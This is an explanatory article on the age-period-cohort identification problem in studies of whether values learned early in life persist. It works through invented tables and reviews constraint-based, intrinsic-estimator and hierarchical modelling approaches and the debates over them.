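# The age-period-cohort identification problem in studies of whether early values last

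## The claim that early values last, and why age, period and birth year cannot be separated

Researchers who track an outcome such as income, illness or opinion across a population want to know how much of the change comes from people growing older (age), how much from events that affect everyone at once (period), and how much from younger generations replacing older ones (cohort). The age-period-cohort identification problem is the difficulty of separating these three effects. A person's age is the current year minus the year of birth, so any two of these numbers determine the third, and several quite different explanations fit the same figures equally well. In their review of the field, *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, Fosse and Winship (2019) count hundreds, perhaps thousands, of articles and dozens of books, and find little agreement on how to do the analysis.

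Many people believe that values learned early in life remain largely in place through later experience. This claim, known as value persistence, may well be true, but a gap between generations is poor evidence for it. When older and younger people hold different views on religion, race, the family and the state, the reason could be that they grew up at different times, or that the older people have lived longer and changed their views as they aged.

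### Persistence and its rivals

Early researchers of political socialization, the process by which children pick up political loyalties and outlooks, mostly assumed that these last. Sears and Levy, in the handbook chapter *Childhood and Adult Political Development*, suggest that the assumption drew support from psychoanalysis and theories of learning. Few researchers had tested it directly when critics challenged it in the 1970s.

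*Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (Visser and Krosnick, 1998) sets out the positions that had emerged by then on how susceptibility to attitude change, meaning how readily a person's views change under pressure, varies with age. The lifelong persistence view holds that people form their fundamental orientations before adulthood and are very hard to change afterwards. The impressionable years hypothesis puts the formative period later, holding that views are easily changed in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become fixed and stay that way.

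Sears and Levy give several reasons why attitudes should be especially open to change in youth. Young people are encountering political life for the first time. Attitudes also strengthen with practice, as party loyalty does when people vote in one election after another. And people become aware of the wider society at the same age as they are working out who they are. For any of these reasons, the changeable years should last until somewhere in the late twenties.

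According to the related increasing persistence hypothesis, people gradually become less open to change throughout their lives as they gain experience and surround themselves with others who think alike. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin compared this with the impressionable years hypothesis using American election surveys that reinterviewed the same respondents, the earliest of them begun in 1956. The impressionable years hypothesis remains current. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026), a blog post, reports some evidence for it and singles out Krosnick and Alwin's study.

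The lifelong openness view contradicts all of these: people remain at least somewhat changeable until they die. In its strongest version, age makes no difference to how changeable they are. According to the life stages hypothesis, openness is high in youth, low in middle age and high again towards the end of life, when friends die, roles change and arguing back takes more effort.

"Life stages" can refer to how easily people change at different ages, as in Visser and Krosnick's version, or to the direction in which they change, as in the familiar saying that people grow more conservative with age. These meanings are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. A population could be easily influenced at seventy without moving in any consistent direction, or could move steadily to the right while resisting persuasion.

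None of these positions is directly about generations. But if people are open to influence mainly in youth, and the world they grow up in differs from one decade to the next, then generations will differ and stay different. That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but problems arise when we reason in reverse, inferring from differences between generations that people are impressionable mainly in youth.

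### From Mannheim to a statistical model

The sociologist Karl Mannheim wrote the essay *The Problem of Generation* in the late 1920s. Its opening part, *How the Problem Stands at the Moment*, describes earlier writers who hoped to derive a rhythm of history from the length of human life and always cast parents as the conservative force. Mannheim argued that people born around the same time form a generation only if they also share a place and a historical setting, and meet that setting at the same point in their lives. Fosse and Winship also credit him with the idea that societies change partly because each new cohort (people born at about the same time) takes on its own values and carries them until death.

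In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted 1985), the demographer Norman Ryder turned the claim that early values last into a research programme. He used the term "demographic metabolism" for the steady arrival of new cohorts, which lets a society outlive its members and can also transform it. In his account, public opinion in a country could reverse within sixty years without anyone changing their mind.

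The statistical model came in 1973, in Mason and colleagues' *Some Methodological Issues in Cohort Analysis of Archival Data*. It assigns a number to each age group, survey year and birth cohort, and adds the three that apply to predict the outcome. Smith (2020), in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, quotes one of their examples, party loyalty in the United States. The political climate when people first vote may attach them to a party permanently, a bad year for that party may drive some of them away temporarily, and growing older may draw people towards the Republicans. These processes are real and can plausibly happen at once, which is why researchers wanted a model that included all three. Smith points out that Ryder does not mention the identification problem in his essay, but anyone who tries to estimate the model encounters it.

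### The three effects, and the surveys that might reveal them

An age effect is a difference that comes from how long people have lived, whatever their generation. A period effect comes from the calendar year and affects all ages alike. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times.

Bell and Jones (2014), in *Current practice in the modelling of Age, Period and Cohort effects*, borrow a fictional conversation that illustrates all three effects. A man complains that he is always tired and blames getting old (an age effect). His younger colleague suggests that he is stressed because business has been bad this year (a period effect). When the colleague admits to being exhausted too, the older man grumbles that young people are quick to whine and that his own generation was never like that (a cohort effect). Neither he nor anyone listening can know which explanation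 is right.

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of survey. A repeated cross-section asks new people the same questions each time, so it can follow a cohort's average but not an individual. A panel returns to the same people, so it can show who changed. But the equation linking age, year and birth year also holds for panel members. Bell and Jones wrote their paper because researchers with panel data kept overlooking this.

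### One table and three explanations

Suppose a country runs a survey in 1980, 2000 and 2020, and each time asks people aged 20, 40 and 60 whether they support some value. The figures are invented and show the percentage in favour.

| Age | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

Each cohort's results run diagonally down to the right. People born in 1960 were 20 in 1980, 40 in 2000 and 60 in 2020, and their support was 50 percent each time. Support among those born in 1940 was 40 percent in both 1980 and 2000, and among those born in 1980 it was 60 percent in both 2000 and 2020. Support within each cohort stays the same for as long as the survey follows it, and is ten points higher than in the cohort before. This looks like very strong evidence that early values last.

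The slope of each effect is its straight-line part, measured here in percentage points per 20 years. Each of the following sets of slopes reproduces all nine cells exactly.

| Explanation | Age | Period | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations differ and nobody changes | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Everybody changes and generations do not differ | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| All three effects are at work | +5 | −5 | +15 |

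A reader can check a cell by counting steps from the 50 percent among 20-year-olds in 1980. People aged 60 in 2000 are two age steps and one period step further on, and they were born one cohort step earlier. The first set of slopes gives 50 − 10 = 40, the second gives 50 − 20 + 10 = 40, and the third gives 50 + 10 − 5 − 15 = 40. The other cells work out in the same way.

These three accounts describe very different societies. In the first, people form a view when young and keep it. In the second, each person's support for the value falls by ten points with every 20 years of age, while support across the whole country rises by ten points every 20 calendar years. The two changes cancel out, so each person's answer stays the same. Early learning creates no difference between generations in this account. A person born in 1940 and a person born in 2000 would give the same answer if they could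 be questioned at the same age in the same year, which is impossible. In the third account, the effect of upbringing is 50% larger than the raw figures suggest, and a slight rise in support with age cancels out a slight decline over the years.

A reader could reasonably prefer the first explanation because it involves only one effect, whereas the second seems contrived because it requires age and period effects to cancel exactly.

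Perhaps one should prefer the simplest explanation for this table, but its figures are invented, and real cohorts are rarely so neat. Suppose each cohort rises by three points per 20 years, while each survey still finds people of a given age ten points more favourable than the last survey did. Age, period and cohort slopes of (+3, 0, +10), (0, +3, +7) and (−7, +10, 0) then all fit. Each uses two non-zero effects, so simplicity cannot decide between them. Bell and Jones insist that a researcher who leaves out one of the three effects should have a theory that says it is absent. A model's failure to run with all three is no reason to think that one of them is zero.

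### Why the fit never changes

Write A for age, P for the survey year and C for the year of birth, all counted in 20-year steps from the 20-year-olds of 1980. Let α, π and γ be the slopes for age, period and cohort. The straight-line part of the model is

Y = μ + αA + πP + γC

where Y is the percentage in favour and μ is the starting value, here 50. Since age equals period minus cohort, the quantity A − P + C is zero in every cell. Multiply it by any number at all, call the number ν, and it is still zero. So it can go into the equation without disturbing a single prediction:

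Y = μ + (α + ν)A + (π − ν)P + (γ + ν)C

Raising the age and cohort slopes by any amount ν and lowering the period slope by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged. Fosse and Winship state the problem in this form, as does Bell (2020) in *Age period cohort analysis*. In the invented table, setting ν to −10 turns the first explanation into the second, and setting it to +5 turns the first into the third.

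The shift leaves two sums unchanged because ν cancels in each. The first, α + π (age plus period), is the change within a cohort from one survey to the next, which is 0 in the table. The second, γ + π (cohort plus period), is the change from one survey to the next among people of a fixed age, which is 10. The data determine both sums but not the individual slopes, so every set of slopes that fits the table has the form (ν, −ν, 10 + ν).

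These combinations form a straight line, called the line of solutions, when plotted with one axis for each slope. Bell stresses that the line rules out many combinations, even though it allows many. The slopes (+10, +10, +10), for example, are not on it and cannot have produced the table. Knowing one slope from another source would also fix the other two. But the table cannot determine which point on the line is correct, so a researcher who wants a single answer has to add a constraint, an assumption that picks one point. Some popular estimators include such a constraint implicitly. A weaker assumption, such as one about the sign of an effect, narrows the answer only to a stretch of the line.

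### What the data do settle

Survey data cannot separate the linear slopes of the age, period and birth-year effects, but they can identify each effect's curvature, meaning its departures from a straight line. The table shows why.

Among the four cells in the top left corner, adding the two that belong to the cohort born in 1960 and subtracting the other two gives 50 + 50 − 60 − 40 = 0. Ages 20 and 40 and the years 1980 and 2000 each occur once with a plus and once with a minus, so the age and period effects cancel, whatever their shape. This leaves twice the effect of the 1960 cohort, minus the effects of the cohorts on either side of it. Since the result is zero, the 1960 cohort's effect lies exactly on the straight line between those of its neighbours.

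Suppose instead that people born in 1960 had lived through something that permanently raised their support by six points, so that their diagonal read 56, 56, 56. The same sum would be 56 + 56 − 60 − 40 = 12, and half of that is the six points. Both explanations of the table would give the same six points, because the shift by ν changes only the straight-line trends in age, period and birth year, and leaves any departure from those trends unchanged.

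Repeated surveys can test whether one generation stands out from those just before and just after it, as scholars have argued for Americans who first voted during the New Deal. This is a claim about curvature in the trend across cohorts. The surveys cannot test whether each generation is more liberal than the last, because that is a claim about the trend's slope. They can show that the slope increased after some date, but not whether the trend was upward to begin with.

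The cancelling in the four-cell sum works only if the effects simply add up. Bell gives the example of a war that kills mainly young men, where the effect of the year depends on age. Such interactions enter the sum and can be mistaken for a peculiarity of one cohort. Fosse and Winship note that each interaction added to the model makes the identification problem worse.

### More respondents, more years, other designs

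The invented table has no sampling error. Even if each cell were the answer of every 20-year-old or 60-year-old in the country, all three explanations would still fit. More respondents give a better estimate of each cell, and so of where the line of solutions lies, but they don't rule out any solution on that line. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, an article written for psychologists, states that the problem remains even if researchers observe the whole population.

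Bell and Jones discuss a study of voter turnout with more than 800,000 observations of 16,000 citizens over 58 ballots. The study reported age, period and cohort effects from a model that included terms for only period and cohort. Its large sample did not provide the information needed to separate the three effects.

Waiting for later data doesn't show which explanation is right either. If each effect continues along its line, the first explanation predicts 80 percent support among 20-year-olds in 2040. So do the second (50 plus three period steps of 10) and the third (50 − 15 + 45). Fosse and Winship note that the identification problem does not affect forecasts of this type. A successful forecast is therefore no evidence that the forecaster has the right explanation.

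Simpler designs still have this problem, but it is harder to see. A cross-section, which is a survey at one date, compares older people with younger people. In 1980 support falls by ten points for each 20 years of age. This slope is α − γ, the age slope minus the cohort slope, because people who are 20 years older were also born 20 years earlier. The survey can't separate the two effects, so researchers will attribute the slope to whichever one they expect to matter.

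A study that follows a single cohort removes cohort differences, because everyone in it was born at the same time, but it cannot separate age from period, because its members age at the same rate as the calendar advances. The measured slope is α + π, the sum of the age and period effects. For the people born in 1960 it is zero, which could mean either that neither effect was present or that the two cancelled. A flat line for one cohort is probably the most persuasive evidence for persistence, but on its own it is not enough to distinguish a generation that kept its values from one that was losing them with age while period effects offset the loss.

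### What the labels stand for

Even if we knew the true slopes, they would explain less than one might hope. Deaths rose during the Second World War, as Bell remarks, because of the war and not because of the years themselves. The sociologist Clifford Clogg, whom Fosse and Winship quote, called age, period and cohort "merely indicators of other variables" that are the real causes. No experiment could change a person's year of birth while keeping both their age and the date the same. Bell thinks that would take a time machine, or some technology for altering how fast people age.

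In a passage that Smith quotes, Ryder compares the cohort to categories such as social class, which have explanatory power as "surrogate indices for the common experiences of many persons". Those common experiences need not be early ones. Even an undisputed cohort effect would therefore not settle whether early values last, because cohorts differ in more than what they learned as children.

Schooling is an obvious difference between cohorts. Visser and Krosnick cite census figures showing that 18 percent of Americans aged 18 to 24 had completed at least a year of college in 1952, compared with 45 percent in 1993. If graduates hold different values, cohorts will differ for that reason alone. College might change values through what it teaches the young, which would fit the impressionable years hypothesis. It might equally change them through the jobs and incomes it leads to, which continue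 to affect people for forty years. Schooling also distorts comparisons of how firmly people hold their views. Better educated people resist political persuasion more, so a well-schooled young cohort can look more settled than its age alone would make it.

Cohorts also differ in their circumstances later in life. Smith describes Louis Chauvel's work on the French generation of 1968, which moved from street protest into elected office in the 1981 legislative elections and stayed there, leaving little room for those who came after. If those later cohorts became more cynical about politics as a result, surveys would show a cohort effect that might last the rest of their lives, even though its cause lay in their thirties and forties.

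Deaths also change the make-up of a cohort, because some groups die younger than others. Women outlive men, and Visser and Krosnick add that non-white Americans have had shorter lives than white Americans, so the oldest groups in a survey differ from the cohorts they once were. Imagine a cohort of 1,000 people, half of whom support some value at age 20. By age 60, 100 of the supporters and 200 of the opponents have died. If nobody has changed sides, support among the 700 survivors is now 57 percent, and a reader of the survey would think that people had changed their minds. If the survey instead finds 50 percent support, the cohort looks stable, although a net 50 supporters must have become opponents.

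A cohort's average can stay the same while its members change their views, even if none of them die. If 50 percent of a cohort hold a view in two successive surveys, it may be that nobody changed, or that a fifth of the cohort adopted the view while another fifth dropped it. Visser and Krosnick make this criticism of the many studies that track cohort averages. The claim that early values last is about individuals keeping what they learned. Panel studies have a real advantage in testing it, since they follow the same people and let researchers count those who changed.

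### A second equation of the same kind

One way to get past the labels of age, period and cohort is to study a formative experience directly, such as a war, a reform or a year of lessons. Researchers can then ask how old people were when they experienced it and how much of it they got. To test whether early values last, they also need to know how long the effect lasts. But this raises a second identification problem, because age at testing equals age at exposure plus time since exposure, so the three cannot all vary independently.

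Suppose a course of lessons shifts a value. The effect is 8 points among people who took the course at 10 and answer a survey at 30, 6 points among those who took it at 10 and answer at 40, and 8 points among those who took it at 20 and answer at 40. Two explanations fit these figures. The first is that the effect fades by two points a decade after the course, and the age at which people took it makes no difference. The second is that the effect doesn't fade with time since the course, but is two points larger for people who took it at 20 than at 10, and two points smaller for each decade older people are when surveyed. We therefore can't tell from these figures alone whether the effect lasts or whether the course has a stronger effect at 20 than at 10.

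When the experience is a single dated event, this equation is equivalent to the old one. American women gained the right to vote nationwide in 1920. Smith recounts a study by Firebaugh and Chen of elections from 1952 to 1988, which found that the older a cohort of women had been in 1920, the further its turnout lagged behind that of men of the same generation. Women who had been too young in 1920 to notice their exclusion, or who were born later, voted at the same rate as men. The result is impressive because the lag lasted decades after the law changed, and the comparison with men removes whatever affected both sexes alike. But a woman's age in 1920 is 1920 minus her birth year, so age at exposure is equivalent to cohort. Time since exposure is the election year minus 1920, so it is equivalent to period. Dose also rises with age at exposure, because a woman who was older in 1920 had lived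 longer under the old rule.

Staggered dates remove part of this problem. If one region changes its law ten years before another, two people born in the same year can meet the change at different ages, so birth year alone no longer determines age at exposure. But the second equation still holds. If both people are surveyed on the same day, the one who met the change younger has also had ten more years for its effect to fade.

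## Finding the assumption behind a single estimate

Most studies of changing values report one estimate each for the effects of age, period and cohort, or report two of these and leave out the third. Since a whole line of solutions fits the data, every such study relies on a constraint to pick one. Some researchers state the constraint openly, while others impose it through a choice that looks technical, such as how wide to make the birth cohorts or which statistical model to fit. A reader who finds the constraint can ask whether it is believable and what estimates the same data would have given under a different one.

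### Leaving out one of the three

A researcher explaining support for a value might include age and year of birth but leave out the calendar year. Fosse and Winship call dropping a variable by far the most common approach, and note that researchers don't always say they are doing it. Leaving a variable out assumes that its slope and curvature are both zero. The data can test whether the curvature is zero. If some event had raised support by six points at every age in 2000 but not in 1980 or 2020, a model without period effects would fit the 2000 results badly. Fosse and Winship recommend running this test before dropping a variable.

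This test can show that a model needs a variable, but passing it doesn't show that the variable is safe to leave out. In the previous section's invented table, none of the three effects has any curvature, so a researcher could drop any one of them without losing fit. Dropping either period or age yields the explanation that generations differ and nobody changes, while dropping cohort yields the explanation that everybody changes and generations do not differ.

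### Setting two groups equal

In the 1973 paper that introduced the three-way model, Mason and colleagues kept all three variables and assumed that two groups within one of them had the same effect. The two groups are usually adjacent. For example, in a later study of tuberculosis, Mason and Smith assumed that ages 5 to 9 and 10 to 14 had equal effects.

Although that claim is only about children, it determines the results for everyone. The data already determine the curvature of the age effect, meaning how much each step from one age group to the next differs from the other steps. Once a researcher sets one step to zero, all the other steps and the age slope are fixed. The age slope then determines the period and cohort slopes.

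Willard Rodgers objected in 1982 that such a constraint only seems trivial. In a passage that Fosse and Winship quote, he calls it "exquisitely precise" and warns that its effects multiply, so that a slight mismatch with reality can distort the estimates badly. For example, a survey with 12 five-year age groups and eight rounds, held five years apart, covers 19 birth cohorts. Suppose the researcher sets the two youngest age groups equal when ageing in fact raises support by one point between them, a difference smaller than the sampling error of most surveys. The constraint lowers the age slope by one point per step. Along the line of solutions, this also lowers the cohort slope by one point per step and raises the period slope by the same amount. There are 18 steps from the oldest cohort to the youngest, so the study understates the difference between them by 18 points.

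Smith, Mason and Fienberg replied in the same year. According to Fosse and Winship, they held that researchers should base these constraints on explicit theory. This is a fair answer where a suitable theory exists, but few theories of value change are exact enough to imply that two age groups do not differ at all. Fosse and Winship find that most researchers have chosen their constraints arbitrarily, with the tuberculosis study a notable exception. Researchers cannot use measures of fit to detect a wrong constraint, because models with different equality constraints fit equally well.

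They also suggest imposing several constraints at once, since the data can then contradict them. How much this helps depends on the constraints. If a researcher sets three neighbouring age groups equal, the data can show that the three don't lie on a straight line, but can't show whether that line slopes. Setting two age groups equal and two survey years equal is a stricter test, because the data may be inconsistent with both slopes being zero. The invented table is consistent with both being zero, even if the true explanation is that everybody changes, with an age slope of −10 and a period slope of +10. In that case both assumptions are false, but they pass the test because their errors cancel.

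Researchers impose the same kind of constraint when they sort people into broad generations but record age and survey year exactly. A model that compares "baby boomers" with "Generation X" assigns the same cohort effect to someone born in 1946 and someone born in 1964. In *Another 'futile quest'?*, Bell and Jones (2014) argue that coarser groups only hide the identification problem. The model can produce an estimate because the researcher has assumed that cohort effects don't vary within a group, and the estimate will be right only if the real generations begin and end where the researcher's do. Bell and Jones cite work by Osmond and Gardner in which different groupings of the same data gave very different results.

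### Inglehart's postmaterialists

The best-known research on lasting values depends on an assumption about ageing. From 1971 onwards, the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grew up in the peace and prosperity of post-war Western Europe had different priorities from their elders. His scarcity hypothesis is that people care most about whatever is in short supply. His socialization hypothesis is that conditions in youth shape those priorities for life. Together they imply that people who grow up with hunger and war become "materialists", who put order and economic stability first, while people who grow up secure become "postmaterialists", who care more about self-expression and having a say.

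Surveys measured materialist and postmaterialist values by asking people to choose the two most important of four national goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in political decisions, and protecting freedom of speech. People who chose the first two were classed as materialists, those who chose the last two as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed.

The young were much more postmaterialist than the old. Inglehart recognised that this could be an effect of age, so he followed birth cohorts through repeated European surveys over several decades. The balance of postmaterialists over materialists rose and fell within each cohort, but the cohorts did not become steadily more materialist as they aged, and the younger ones stayed well above the older ones. He concluded that the gap was a lasting difference between generations.

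Flat cohort lines show that the age slope and the period slope add up to about zero. Inglehart's conclusion also depends on ageing having no effect of its own. Given the flat lines, this is the same as assuming that nothing was steadily moving people of all ages in one direction. If growing older does make people more materialist, perhaps because they have children and take on mortgages, then some trend over the years must have offset that effect, and the difference between generations is smaller than it looks.

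Inglehart's critics suggested possible causes of such a trend. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt argued in 1991 that the four goals include prices but not jobs. When inflation fell and unemployment rose in the 1980s, people who were worried about the economy had less reason to choose "fighting rising prices" and could not choose a goal about jobs instead. Some of them would then have chosen postmaterialist goals even though their values had not changed. Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor argued in 1993 that schooling and the state of the economy at the time of the survey mattered more than conditions in a person's youth.

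Inglehart, writing with Paul Abramson, replied that his theory had always allowed for the effects of current conditions. Inflation pushed every cohort towards materialism for a while, the cohorts moved back when it subsided, and the gaps between them remained.

This is a good reply to the claim that inflation explains everything. The dips and recoveries are curvature, which can be identified from the surveys, and a response to prices alone would not keep the young more postmaterialist than the old year after year. The reply is weaker on the slope, because inflation also fell overall between the start of the series in the mid-1970s and its end in the 1990s. If that fall steadily raised postmaterialism in every cohort, flat lines mean that something offset the increase, and ageing is the obvious candidate.

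Suppose, with invented figures, that the cohort lines are flat and that each cohort scores ten points higher than the cohort born ten years earlier. If falling inflation added three points a decade at every age, ageing took away three points a decade, and the cohort slope is seven instead of ten. The period trend would have to be ten points a decade to remove the cohort slope altogether. Inglehart could therefore still be right that generations differ if there was a modest trend of the kind his critics described, but he would be wrong that people's values do not change with age.

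### The same step in American surveys

James Davis took a similar step for many questions at once in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement* (2010). He analysed 178 items from the General Social Survey, which has included many of the same questions since 1972. His data came from some 41,000 Americans aged 25 and over, surveyed from 1975 to 2008. He accepted that nobody can estimate all three effects separately, and set out to compare the sizes of two of them.

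For each item he ran one regression that measured the effect of birth year among people of the same age, and another that measured the effect of age among people born in the same year. As he says, the first result actually combines cohort and period effects, and the second combines age and period effects. He classed an item as "definitely cohort" when the first was large and the second close to zero. Thirty items qualified, among them attitudes to free speech, marijuana and homosexuality. Of the 34 attitude items with a large enough pattern to analyse, he found that cohort drove 16 and age drove only one, approval of sex between teenagers. He inferred that ageing seldom changes attitudes.

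Davis introduces the constraint when he interprets the results that are close to zero. He knows that age plus period can be zero because the two cancel, but he rules this out because age and survey year are almost uncorrelated in his data (the correlation is 0.025). That correlation means only that the average age of the people surveyed hardly changed between 1975 and 2008. His result comes from following people born in the same year, and among them age and survey year rise together exactly, as he points out earlier in the paper. Age and year are also uncorrelated in the invented table, because every age appears in every year. His rule would therefore class that table as "definitely cohort", even if everybody changed and generations did not differ.

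Davis checked his method on 38 items that cannot change after the age of 18, such as where people lived at 16 or how much schooling their parents had. Nineteen showed a pattern large enough to classify, and the method classified none of those as driven by age. But age and period effects are zero for such items, so the method's assumption was true in every case. The check doesn't test how well the method works for attitudes that people can change.

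Hidden assumptions can also explain why studies of the same topic disagree. Researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about the roles of age, period and cohort effects in Americans' growing acceptance of homosexuality. Ekstam (2021), in *The Liberalization of American Attitudes to Homosexuality*, examined two measures of tolerance in surveys spanning more than four decades and traced the conflict to the different assumptions earlier researchers had made, but not defended, to get an answer.

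The previous section's other invented pattern shows how this happens. Over 20 years, tolerance rises by three points within each cohort and by ten points at any given age. Researchers who leave out period effects will report that tolerance rises by three points as people age, while those who leave out cohort effects will report that it falls by seven. Both will have calculated correctly. Ekstam advises basing the assumption on what is already known about the case, from theories of socialization and from research on how ageing affects attitudes to minorities.

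### The intrinsic estimator

Many researchers would prefer a method that makes the choice for them. In a series of articles from 2000 onwards, Fu, Yang and Land promoted the intrinsic estimator as a general-purpose tool for separating age, period and cohort effects. It picks the solution whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. On a graph of the line of solutions, this is the point closest to the origin, where all the effects would be zero.

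The invented table gives an example, simplified here to the three slopes. Every solution has the form (ν, −ν, 10 + ν) for age, period and cohort, so the rule is to minimise ν² + ν² + (10 + ν)². The minimum is at ν = −3.33, which gives an age slope of −3.33, a period slope of +3.33 and a cohort slope of 6.67 points per 20 years.

If the researcher expresses the cohort slope per 10 years instead of per 20, the number for any given solution is half as large, so it adds only a quarter as much to the sum of squares. The smallest sum now falls at ν = −1.11, where the cohort slope is 4.44 points per 10 years, or 8.89 per 20. If the researcher expresses the slope per 40 years, the estimate is 3.33 per 20. A change of units should never alter a finding, but here switching from 10-year to 40-year units cuts the estimated difference between generations by more than half.

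In published work, the estimator uses a separate coefficient for each age group, year and cohort. The invented table has three ages and three years but five cohorts. A cohort trend therefore adds more to the sum of squares than an equally steep age or year trend, because it covers more groups and has larger values at the two ends. Minimising the sum of squares of all eleven effects, each measured from the average for its type (age, year or cohort), gives a cohort slope of only 2.86.

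Liying Luo argued in 2013 that the intrinsic estimator, like older methods, imposes a constraint, and that this constraint is essentially arbitrary. In *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes* (2014), Luo, Hodges and colleagues reran three published analyses to see how much the results depended on the coding scheme, which is how a researcher turns groups into numbers. A common scheme measures each group against the overall average, while others measure it against the first or last group. In an ordinary regression, this choice makes no difference once the results are on the same scale.

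For the intrinsic estimator it made a great deal of difference. One of the three studies was about Americans' scores on a vocabulary test from 1976 to 2000, and the same answers gave these results:

| Groups compared with | Change with age | Change over the years | Change across birth cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall average | Rises, then falls from age 60 | Falls a little until 1986–90, then rises sharply | Little trend |
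| The first group | Rises, then falls from the thirties | Rises throughout | Falls |
| The last group | Rises throughout | Falls sharply, then stays flat | Rises |

A researcher using the middle row would report that each generation knows fewer words than the last, and one using the bottom row would report the opposite. In the second study, on deaths among American women from 1960 to 1999, the period trend in mortality rose under one scheme and fell under another. The estimates differed less in the third study, on trust in other people, but the trend in trust between the cohorts born in 1892 and 1942 changed from rising to flat when the comparison was with the first group.

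Luo and colleagues also prove that for any solution on the line, some coding scheme makes the intrinsic estimator give that solution. A stated constraint, such as equal effects for two age groups, at least means the same thing under every scheme.

The estimator is unbiased and has the smallest sampling variance of any estimator of its type, as its supporters stress, but "unbiased" here means only that estimates from repeated samples would average out to what the method gives for the whole population. That result is the solution closest to the origin under that coding scheme, and there is no reason to expect the real age, period and cohort effects to lie there. Fosse and Winship describe a version that does not vary with the number of groups, but they recommend it only as a place to start looking along the line.

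### The hierarchical model

Yang and Land proposed a different solution in 2006, and researchers soon applied it to happiness, voter turnout, obesity and churchgoing. Their hierarchical model groups people by survey year and birth cohort, much as pupils can be grouped by school and neighbourhood. Age and its square enter as ordinary variables. The year and cohort effects enter as random effects, meaning the model treats them as draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Yang and Land argued that using the square of age, or grouping cohorts into five-year bands, was enough to solve the identification problem.

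The model tends to set the cohort slope close to zero, which is a serious problem for studies of persistence. When Fosse and Winship fitted it to American data on party independence, trust and vocabulary, the cohort effects fluctuated around a flat line each time. They found the same flat trend in published studies that used the model. If each generation keeps the values of its youth, there should be a cohort trend wherever the conditions of youth have been changing steadily. Because the model tends to remove that trend, choosing it largely determines the result of the test.

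Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, prove why this happens in the simplest case, where only the cohort effects are random. Fitting the model means balancing the gap between the predictions and the data against a penalty that grows with the squares of the random effects. Any solution with a cohort slope can be shifted along the line of solutions until that slope is zero, with the age and period slopes changing to compensate. The predictions stay the same, but the penalty falls because the cohort effects are smaller. So a solution with a cohort slope can never be the best one, whatever the data are. For the invented table, this model gives an age slope of −10, a period slope of +10 and a cohort slope of zero.

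The constraint is harder to see when both the period and cohort effects are random, as in Yang and Land's version. Luo and Hodges simulated data in which the only real effect was a cohort trend with a fixed slope, and varied the trend's curvature. With no curvature, the model attributed the trend to age and period in all 100 data sets. With moderate curvature it got the answer right in 6 out of 100, and with high curvature in all 100. An effect's curvature is no evidence of its slope, so the model was right in these cases by luck.

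They also fitted six versions of the model to the political views of more than 46,000 Americans surveyed between 1974 and 2014, changing only which effects were random. When age effects were random, the results showed the country growing substantially more conservative over the period, each cohort being less conservative than the last, and age making little difference. When period and cohort effects were random, the results showed people growing more conservative as they aged, and baby boomers being more liberal than the generations before and after them.

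### The dispute over the hierarchical model

Simulation has an advantage over real surveys in this dispute because the researcher knows the true effects. Bell and Jones tested the model in seven scenarios, with 1,000 data sets for each scenario and 20,000 simulated people in each data set. They started the calculations from the correct values to give the model the best chance of recovering them.

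The model recovered the period and cohort effects well when they varied randomly without a trend. When Bell and Jones added a steady cohort trend alongside the age effect, its estimates showed a period trend and no age or cohort trend. Grouping the cohorts into five-year bands, one of Yang and Land's two remedies, produced errors of the same average size but made them less consistent, so different data sets from the same process gave different mixtures of the three effects. The bands helped only when the simulated cohorts changed in five-year jumps and the researcher's bands matched those jumps exactly.

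Bell and Jones then added birth year to the model as an ordinary variable. This gave the right answer when there was no period trend, but when there was one, the model wrongly divided it between age and cohort. In effect, they had replaced an assumption about the cohort slope with one about the period slope.

Bell and Jones suspect that the model has misled researchers on questions close to this one. Ruth Dassonneville used it to study how often Dutch voters switched parties between 1971 and 2010. She found a strong period trend and much weaker cohort effects, and said this raised questions about earlier research that had found generations crucial. Bell and Jones think that age and cohort effects together could easily have produced the same pattern.

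Reither, Land and colleagues (2015) defended the model in *Clarifying Hierarchical Age-Period-Cohort Models*, the last of several exchanges. They argue that it performs well when its basic assumptions hold, and that Bell and Jones contrived data that violate them. They say a careful analyst would have seen from simple plots and fit statistics that the simulated data contained no period effects and that age and cohort were entangled. They recovered the true effects with a suitably specified model. They accept that such models fail when the effects are exact mathematical trends with no random variation.

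Part of this defence is reasonable, since researchers should look at the data before fitting a model and real social trends are never perfectly straight. But plots and fit statistics can show only that the period effects have no curvature, not that their slope is zero. Reither and colleagues recovered the right answer because the simulated data happened to have no period trend. As for the objection that the data were contrived, the model failed because of a steady difference from one cohort to the next, which Inglehart and many others believe exists. A model that fails in that situation is a poor choice for testing their claim.

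In *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, Matsumoto (2023) fitted three Bayesian models to each of 13 artificial datasets, which covered every essentially different combination of rising, falling and flat trends in the three effects. A Bayesian model combines the data with a prior, an assumption made beforehand about which effects are likely. One model resembles the hierarchical model, with separate random effects for age, period and cohort. Another, ridge regression, is close to the intrinsic estimator. The third, a random-walk model, assumes that neighbouring groups have similar effects.

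The random-effects and ridge models each recovered the truth only in the 4 cases out of 13 that had no cohort trend. Two of the 13 cases correspond to the first two explanations of the invented table, and for both, the random-effects result was that people change and generations do not differ.

Matsumoto attributes the bias to the number of groups. He used ten age groups and ten periods, which make 19 cohorts, and the prior penalises a slope more heavily when it runs across more groups. The penalty on a cohort slope is therefore about seven times the penalty on an equal age slope. This ratio alone implies that ridge regression will remove about 78 percent of the cohort trend when only cohorts differ. In the simulation, it removed 77 percent.

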